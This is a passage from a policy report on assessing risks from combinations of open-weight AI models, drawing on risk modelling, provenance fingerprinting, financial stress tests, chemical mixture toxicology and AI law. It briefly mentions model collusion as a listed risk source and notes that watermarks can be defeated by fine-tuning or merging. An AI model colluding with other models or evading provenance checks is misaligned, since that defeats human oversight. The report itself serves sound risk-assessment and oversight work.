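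Their caution is justified, because uncertainty grows quickly when factors are multiplied. Suppose a model has five factors, and the true value of each may be up to three times higher or lower than the estimate. If all five errors go in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel. Independent errors combine on a logarithmic scale like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the typical range is

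3^√5 ≈ 12

times higher or lower.

| Number of factors | All errors in one direction | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 3 | 27-fold | 7-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 12-fold |
| 10 | 59,049-fold | 32-fold |

If a scenario has five factors and a best estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year, independent errors in the factors give a range from about 1 in 860 to 1 in 117,000. At worst, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 41 or as low as 1 in 2.4 million. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an expert who overrates AI in one factor will probably overrate it in all of them. If each pair of errors had a correlation of one half, the range would be about 1 in 140 to 1 in 700,000. Breaking a scenario into more steps helps only if the assessor can estimate the smaller steps more accurately than the larger ones.

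Risk models compare risks more reliably than they estimate total risk. If a new model doubles one factor and leaves the other four unchanged, the risk doubles whatever the values of those four. Risk models are therefore better suited to ranking releases or defences than to deciding whether the total risk is tolerable. Doubling a risk of 1 in 117,000 might be acceptable, but doubling a risk of 1 in 860 probably would not be.

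Risk models can leave out the effect of combining AI models, depending on which test scores are entered. SaferAI's risk models measure AI capability by scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. If an assessor enters the best single model's score, the estimate omits any gain from chaining, however careful the rest of the calculation. The assessor could instead run the benchmark with the whole pool of models and enter that score. The estimates also go out of date, partly because attackers adapt to new defences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes this adaptation as a standing problem in cybersecurity that quickly makes models built on past data obsolete.

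### Deciding whether to publish

Someone still has to turn these results into a decision. Tse and colleagues propose judging a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will use the model.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm with it, from malicious users to ordinary mistakes.
- Enabling capability: the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning.
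- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses a threshold when environment, threat and capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make an overall judgement instead of passing or failing each dimension separately. An overall judgement allows for interactions that a checklist would miss, but two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

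The judgement places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow up reports of harm |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, or only to vetted users |
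| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

The condition for the green zone is hard to meet because the developer has to consider versions it will never see. In the yellow zone, staged access ends once the weights are public, leaving mainly safety training, whose durability is uncertain. Tse and colleagues therefore say estimates of the remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty for open models than for closed ones.

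This procedure has no clear place for combinations of models. None of its four dimensions specifically covers the other models in the pool, although an assessor could include them by redefining enabling capability as the most an actor could get from the weights and the rest of the pool together. The rules for repeating tests have a similar gap. Developers should retest the affected parts after a material change to their own model's training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release, but nothing in the rules prompts them to retest when another company publishes a model that complements theirs.

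The periodic review of cumulative trends might catch this, but Tse and colleagues don't specify how often developers should hold it or what baseline they should use. Capability trends could also look flat even as two mediocre models that complement each other were released. A more direct rule would be for developers to retest whenever another developer publishes a model that does well at a step where their own fails. A table of each model's results at each step would make such cases easy to notice, and would require one test per step for each new release. A developer whose model was still in the yellow zone, available only through an API, could then test the chains most likely to work in full and delay publishing the weights if one succeeded.

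## Assessing the whole ecosystem after release

After release, developers can no longer respond to a bad test result by keeping the weights private. Defenders can still use the result to decide what to prepare for, and developers can use it when they make decisions about their next model. Researchers can also start to study how people use the model, though the records are partial and most describe one model at a time.

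### Downloads and hosting logs

*The ATOM Report* (2026) measures the adoption of open language models mainly by cumulative downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses an internal, deduplicated version of the platform's weekly download history back to June 2020. Outsiders who work from the public counts get slightly different results.

Even cleaner counts would show little about how models are used. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) examines Spaces, the demos and small applications that people publish on Hugging Face. A Space can list the models it uses, so researchers could count how often two models appear in the same application. This would be direct evidence that people combine models, but it would cover only the combinations they are willing to make public.

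Hosting companies have better data because they process the requests themselves. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, notes that a host that runs models for its users can monitor use much as an application developer can. OpenRouter, for example, could in principle notice that one account keeps passing one model's output to another. No other record would show chains so directly. Most chains would be harmless, such as a cheap model sorting emails for a better one to answer. Someone who wanted to hide a chain could split it between two hosts or run one of the models at home.

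### Declared parents and fingerprints

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's parent in a tag. *The ATOM Report* uses this tag to find derivatives, counts only those with more than five downloads, and leaves out copies converted for use on personal computers. Leaving out converted copies makes sense for counting new models, but it drops some evidence of private use. A merged model can list several parents, so the tag directly records merging, which is one kind of combination. Uploaders can also leave the tag blank, and someone who has broken the parent's licence has a reason to do so.

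Where nobody has declared a parent, investigators need technical evidence. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds:

- Watermarks are marks that a developer adds on purpose. Some are in the generated output, and a user can switch off the program that adds them. Others are in the weights, either as an unusual response to a particular input or as a faint pattern of noise across the parameters.
- Heritage inference needs no mark. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually stays much closer to its parent than two independently trained models are to each other. Researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone.
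- Proof of training is a cryptographic record with which a developer can show how it trained a model, for instance that it left out a certain kind of data, without publishing the data.

All three have serious limits. Compressing, fine-tuning, merging or pruning a model can make current output watermarks undetectable, and no standard test measures how well a watermark survives several such changes in a row. Proofs of training need too much computing power for large models, and Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful only in niche cases. Heritage inference works best on simple lineages with one parent. Tracing merged or distilled models remains largely unsolved, although a method that needs only a model's outputs might help with distilled ones. Few methods have been tested against people who deliberately hide a model's origin.

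Even small error rates are a problem at scale. Suppose people upload 2,000 models a day, and a platform tests each against 500 well-known base models to find undeclared derivatives. If one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match, the platform gets 100 false matches a day. If 50 of the uploads are undeclared derivatives and the test finds 45 of them, more than two-thirds of the matches are wrong. A platform could use such a test to decide which uploads to examine, but not to remove them automatically.

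Developers also report little about provenance methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the documentation of 16 popular or frequently misused open models, though a developer may use a method without mentioning it.

Fingerprints are most useful for assessing correlated failure. If they show that 40 supposedly independent products share a base model, an assessor knows to test them on the same cases. They give no information about chains, because chaining models together doesn't change their weights.

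### Incidents, and misuse on closed services

Incident reports are the only records of these that start from harm. Partnership on AI includes reporting channels among its 15 recommended measures. But a case is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, suspects AI and knows where to report it, so spectacular cases and well-known models are overrepresented. Reports would provide more information about combinations of models if the form had fields for which models were involved, in what order, and how the reporter knew.

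Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose the police record 40 cases in a year and a platform records 30, with six on both lists. The platform therefore caught six of the 40 police cases, or 15 percent. If it caught the same share of all cases, the total is

30 / 0.15 = 200,

although the two lists together contain only 64. Ecologists estimate fish stocks this way. The method assumes that the lists are independent, and if both tend to catch the same spectacular cases, the true total is higher than 200. It also can't count cases that had no chance of getting onto either list.

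Developers of open models can also learn from abuse of similar closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend this as proxy monitoring, along with checks on publicly hosted derivatives and shared early warnings. If criminals try a new kind of fraud on a closed service, others are probably trying it with downloaded models. If a kind of fraud doesn't appear on closed services, that is weaker evidence that it isn't happening with open models, since the most careful criminals may avoid closed services. Two providers could sometimes reconstruct a chain by comparing banned accounts, but they would still miss any part of it run on a private machine.

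### Stress tests

Financial regulators face a similar problem, since a bank that looks sound by itself can fail along with others or bring them down. One of their tools is the stress test. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), ordinary validation checks whether a model is accurate on average, while a stress test examines what happens under extreme conditions that nobody has seen recently. American supervisors give banks a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession, and work out whether each would survive it. A sensitivity analysis instead changes one factor at a time, and a reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for conditions that would cause it.

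*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a stress test for AI in financial markets. Regulators would simulate a signal that misleads many trading models at once, measure how similar the models are, and follow the effects as the models' trades move prices. Firms whose models closely resembled everyone else's would have to hold more capital. The paper warns that these recommendations depend on the assumptions of its theoretical model.

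The reverse version transfers best to chained risk. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and the best models in the pool succeed at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.02 and 0.8. The best chain then succeeds about 1.4 percent of the time. If the assessor considers 10 percent intolerable, the second step would have to reach

0.10 / (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14.

A new model that completes the second step 14 percent of the time is therefore a reason for alarm, even if it is mediocre at everything else. The assessor can calculate this threshold before such a model exists, and has to lower it whenever another model completes the first or third step more reliably.

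The ordinary version of the test suits risks from shared components. In one possible scenario, someone publishes a simple way to make every model derived from a popular base model give dangerous answers. Testers would estimate how many clinics, banks and schools would be affected, how soon they would find out, and whether they could switch to something else.

Banks must report what they own and owe, and supervisors can check those reports. It is hard to find a substitute for this balance sheet when assessing an ecosystem of AI models. For a clinic, the equivalent would be a list of the models, hosts and filters it depends on, but nobody collects such lists. A bank's capital is a buffer measured in money, whereas society's buffers against AI failures, which include trained staff, patched software and paper records, have no common unit. Supervisors can also order a weak bank to raise capital,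 but they cannot recall a model once it has been published.

### CoVaR

Stress tests depend on someone imagining the right scenario. CoVaR uses past data instead. It starts from value at risk (VaR), a standard measure of one institution's risk. If X is a bank's loss in a given week, its VaR at the level q is the loss that it stays within q percent of the time:

Pr(X ≤ VaR) = q%.

A bank with a 99 percent VaR of 6 percent loses more than that in about one week out of a hundred.

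CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system, given that one institution is in a particular state. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, measure an institution's contribution to systemic risk by a difference:

ΔCoVaR = (system's VaR when the institution is at its own VaR) − (system's VaR when the institution has a median week).

If the system's VaR is 4 percent in a bank's median weeks and 9 percent in its very bad ones, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. Another bank might have the same VaR as the first but a ΔCoVaR of 1 percentage point, and a regulator who looked only at each bank's own risk would treat the two alike.

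Adrian and Brunnermeier calculated the measure from the weekly share returns of all publicly traded American banks, brokers, insurers and property companies between 1971 and mid-2013. They also built a forecasting version from characteristics such as size and debt, because risk tends to build up in calm periods. They report that the forecasting version's value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR during the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

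ΔCoVaR measures statistical association, not causation. A high value can mean either that a bank spreads losses to others or that something else hits them all at once.

Little of the data this requires exists for AI. In finance, weekly share returns measure every institution's losses in the same unit. Even so, 42 years of returns cover about 2,200 weeks, and only about 22 of those are in the worst 1 percent. A record of AI incidents might have two years of monthly counts, incomplete and with no common unit, for models that people replace within a year.

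Researchers could use test cases in place of weeks. Suppose a popular base model fails on 5 percent of cases, and a hundred products fail on an average of 40 percent of those cases and 3 percent of the others. The difference, 37 points, measures how closely the products' failures follow the base model's. It uses averages instead of extreme losses, and hard cases can produce it even when the products are unrelated to the base. But open weights let researchers run an experiment that economists can't, by correcting a flaw in the base, rebuilding some of the products and testing again. If the products still fail, the shared base was probably not the cause.

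CoVaR does not transfer to chains of models, because it measures simultaneous distress among institutions, whereas a chain is dangerous only if every model in it performs well.

### Mixtures of weak chemicals

Toxicologists have studied whether doses that seem harmless separately can do harm together. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, on yeast cells that respond to oestrogen. Kortenkamp explains in a talk about the work, *Endocrine Disruption*, that they estimated the concentration at which each chemical would produce 1 percent of the largest possible effect, then mixed all eight at half that concentration. The mixture had a clearly measurable effect, even though the expected effect of each chemical by itself was too small to measure.

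The researchers compared several ways of predicting the result. Effect summation adds up the separate effects. Independent action treats the chemicals like independent chances:

combined effect = 1 − (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂) × … × (1 − E₈).

Concentration addition adds the doses before working out the effect, as if the chemicals were dilutions of one substance. Eight half-doses then equal four full doses. If one full dose has an effect of 1 percent and the effect grows roughly with the square of the dose, concentration addition predicts about 14 percent for the mixture, slightly less than 16 because the effect levels off. Each half-dose alone has an effect of about 0.25 percent, so the other two methods predict about 2 percent. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose, all three predict about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative, but Kortenkamp says that many such chemicals have response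 curves between these two cases. In the experiment, concentration addition agreed well with the result, and the other two methods' predictions were much too low.

Kortenkamp warned against carrying results from one kind of test to another, so results in yeast may not hold in animals. A later paper, *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture of Estrogenic Chemicals*, found the same pattern in living fish. Chemicals at concentrations that had no effect individually produced an effect of more than 50 percent when combined.

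The most useful lesson for AI is that a dose with "no observed effect" can still have an effect. Toxicologists use the phrase for the highest tested dose whose effect they can't distinguish statistically from zero. In one case, Kortenkamp and his colleagues estimated that such a dose had 9 percent of the maximum effect. Similarly, a study that finds no significant uplift from a model, or an evaluation with 300 clean trials, could have missed a real effect. Even under independent action, which gave the lower predictions here, 100 chemicals with an effect of 1 percent each have a combined effect of 63 percent.

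The comparison fails because models can't be added together the way these chemicals can. Concentration addition works for the chemicals because they all act on the same receptor, so a little of one can replace a little of another. Two equally capable models may also replace each other, but a skilled attacker gains almost nothing from the second. Suppose two models each succeed at a task 10 percent of the time. If they succeed on the same cases, having both still gives 10 percent. If their failures are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, having both gives 19 percent. If one always completes the first of two steps and the other always completes the second, having both can give 100 percent. The separate scores are the same in all three cases, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the right answer for each.

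Accidents among ordinary users are closer to the chemical case, because the harms from faulty chatbots with separate users add up. "Dose" would then mean the number of people exposed multiplied by how often each receives bad advice. For downloaded models, the number of people exposed is mostly unknown.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Harmonised Methodologies for Human Health, Animal Health and Ecological Risk Assessment* calls testing every chemical mixture practically unfeasible and recommends predicting mixture effects from the components. According to *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods*, concentration addition is now the default for many assessments. Yet more than 20 years after the yeast experiment, *Include a mixture allocation factor to improve EU chemical risk management* (2025) criticizes regulators for still mainly assessing substances one by one.

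It proposes dividing each chemical's permitted exposure by a fixed factor to leave room for the others. A similar rule for open models could limit accumulation while still assessing each model by its marginal risk. If society would tolerate a total rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of some harm and expected ten releases, each could add 0.01 points. But the right factor is hard to choose. *Webinar Highlights Addressing Chemical Mixtures Opportunities for the REACH revision*, a summary of a discussion about the EU's main chemicals law, reports that case studies suggest factors from 4 to 500. In the example, those factors would let each model add between 0.0002 and 0.025 points, and no existing test could detect a rise of either size.

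### A periodic review

The review described here combines existing proposals, and nobody seems to have tried it as a whole. It takes its fixed baseline from risk modelling and its scenarios from financial stress tests. The rest extends Tse and colleagues' rules for retesting and periodic review.

1. Choose a fixed baseline, such as the pool of models available at the start of 2023.
2. Write a small set of standing scenarios, each with a described actor, a list of steps and harmless substitute tasks. At least one should involve a shared failure instead of misuse.
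3. Test every major new release on every step. If it passes the limit from a reverse stress test, test the most promising chains in full.
4. Publish the same indicators at regular intervals, and keep details that would help an attacker confidential.

Open weights make the baseline easier to maintain, because the models of 2023 are still available and testers can run them again with current tools. Suppose the 2023 pool scored 4 percent on a scenario at the time and scores 7 percent when retested today, while today's pool scores 20 percent. Better methods would then account for 3 points of the rise and new models for 13. Testers can't rerun closed models that their developers have retired.

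| Indicator | What it would track | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best known chain, compared with the baseline | Cumulative and chained risk | Testers may miss the best chain |
| Share of hosted requests that go to the three largest model families | Dependence on shared components | Leaves out private machines |
| Products' failure rate on cases where a common base fails | Correlated failure | Hard cases can look like shared flaws |
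| Time until half of active derivatives include a published fix | Speed of repair | Depends on declared parentage |
| Estimated incidents, including those missing from the lists | Realised harm | Lists may not be independent |

None of these indicators is a probability of disaster. They would show whether conditions that make one more likely are getting better or worse.

### Who could run it

Government institutes such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States are the obvious candidates to do this testing. They already test open models and compare them with closed ones, and they can handle results that are too sensitive to publish. They generally need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, but they can test public weights without permission. Chains that include closed models are harder to test because the provider's terms and filters may interfere. Institutes usually measure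 how capable a model is, but here they would have to measure what it adds to the other models.

Hosting platforms have the usage data. Tse and colleagues describe them as the place where oversight happens in practice, but Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to find all the models that break platform rules. Platforms also earn money from the activity they would be measuring. It would probably be better if platforms supplied aggregate figures and an institute published the conclusions.

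Developers could run a joint review, but they would be judging their own releases. Universities are more independent, but they would need access to hosting logs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* shows that a platform can give researchers this access.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to individual models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society, in a way that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The paper argues that the stricter duties should apply only if a model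 also poses an actual systemic risk, since an advanced model could have near-perfect safeguards.

On either reading, the definition doesn't cover combinations of models well. Two moderately capable models could be dangerous together even if neither was close to the capability of the most advanced models. Unless the European Commission designated one of them for another reason, neither developer would have the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

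Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. The Code of Practice goes further than the Act on interaction. Its safety chapter lists interactions with other AI models and systems among the sources of risk to consider, along with a model's tendency to collude with others, but it doesn't explicitly require signatories to test their models together with competitors' models. Signatories should update their assessments when the original reasoning no longer holds. The release of a complementary model could be grounds for an update, but the developer would first have to notice that the release mattered.

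California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The definition covers a risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk from a chain of models because another model did part of the work. But because the definition is limited to a single incident, it leaves out harm that builds up gradually.

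The California law also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. That makes it harder for a developer to justify a release by pointing to a rival's, an argument that lets the baseline move. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Neither law expressly requires tests with other developers' models. Both are aimed at large developers, so the maker of a small derivative that completes a dangerous chain would usually fall outside them. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose anonymised yearly summaries could become one of the lists for estimating missed cases.

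No law seems to make anyone responsible for assessing open-weight models as a group. The EU's AI Office comes closest, because it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, including after a warning from its scientific panel. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible for harmful modifications made after release.

### Privacy, cost and small developers

The records that would reveal the most about chains are also the most intrusive. To recognise a chain, a host would have to compare what one customer sends to different models, and to follow it across hosts, companies would have to share customers' identities. Hospitals and law firms run models privately partly to avoid this kind of monitoring. Hosts could instead report only how many accounts use each pair of models, and leave out pairs that only a few accounts use. These counts would show which combinations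 are becoming common, but they would miss a lone attacker. Reviewing the whole ecosystem probably doesn't require identifying individuals, and police investigating a particular crime can seek a warrant.

The testing itself need not be very expensive. With ten scenarios of three steps each, a new model requires 30 tests, so 16 releases require 480. If four of those releases exceed a limit and each leads to 25 tests of full chains, the total is 580 tests, or $5.8 million at a hypothetical price of $10,000 per test. Trials with human participants would cost far more, so the review would have to reserve them for the few results that could change a decision. Writing good scenarios and keeping them secret from developers would add to the cost, and a government might have to pay because no single developer benefits enough to do so.

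Small developers can fairly object to any scheme that gives them new duties. Many people who publish a model do so once, as a hobby or a student project, and could not afford even 30 tests. A duty to register every derivative might also persuade some of them to upload elsewhere, where nobody keeps records. The review could avoid most of these problems by having the reviewer download and test public models, so that their developers would only have to name the parent models. Small models should not be fully exempt from testing, because one of them might supply the missing step in a chain. The reviewer could pay for a quick test of that step on popular derivatives, which would catch some of these models.
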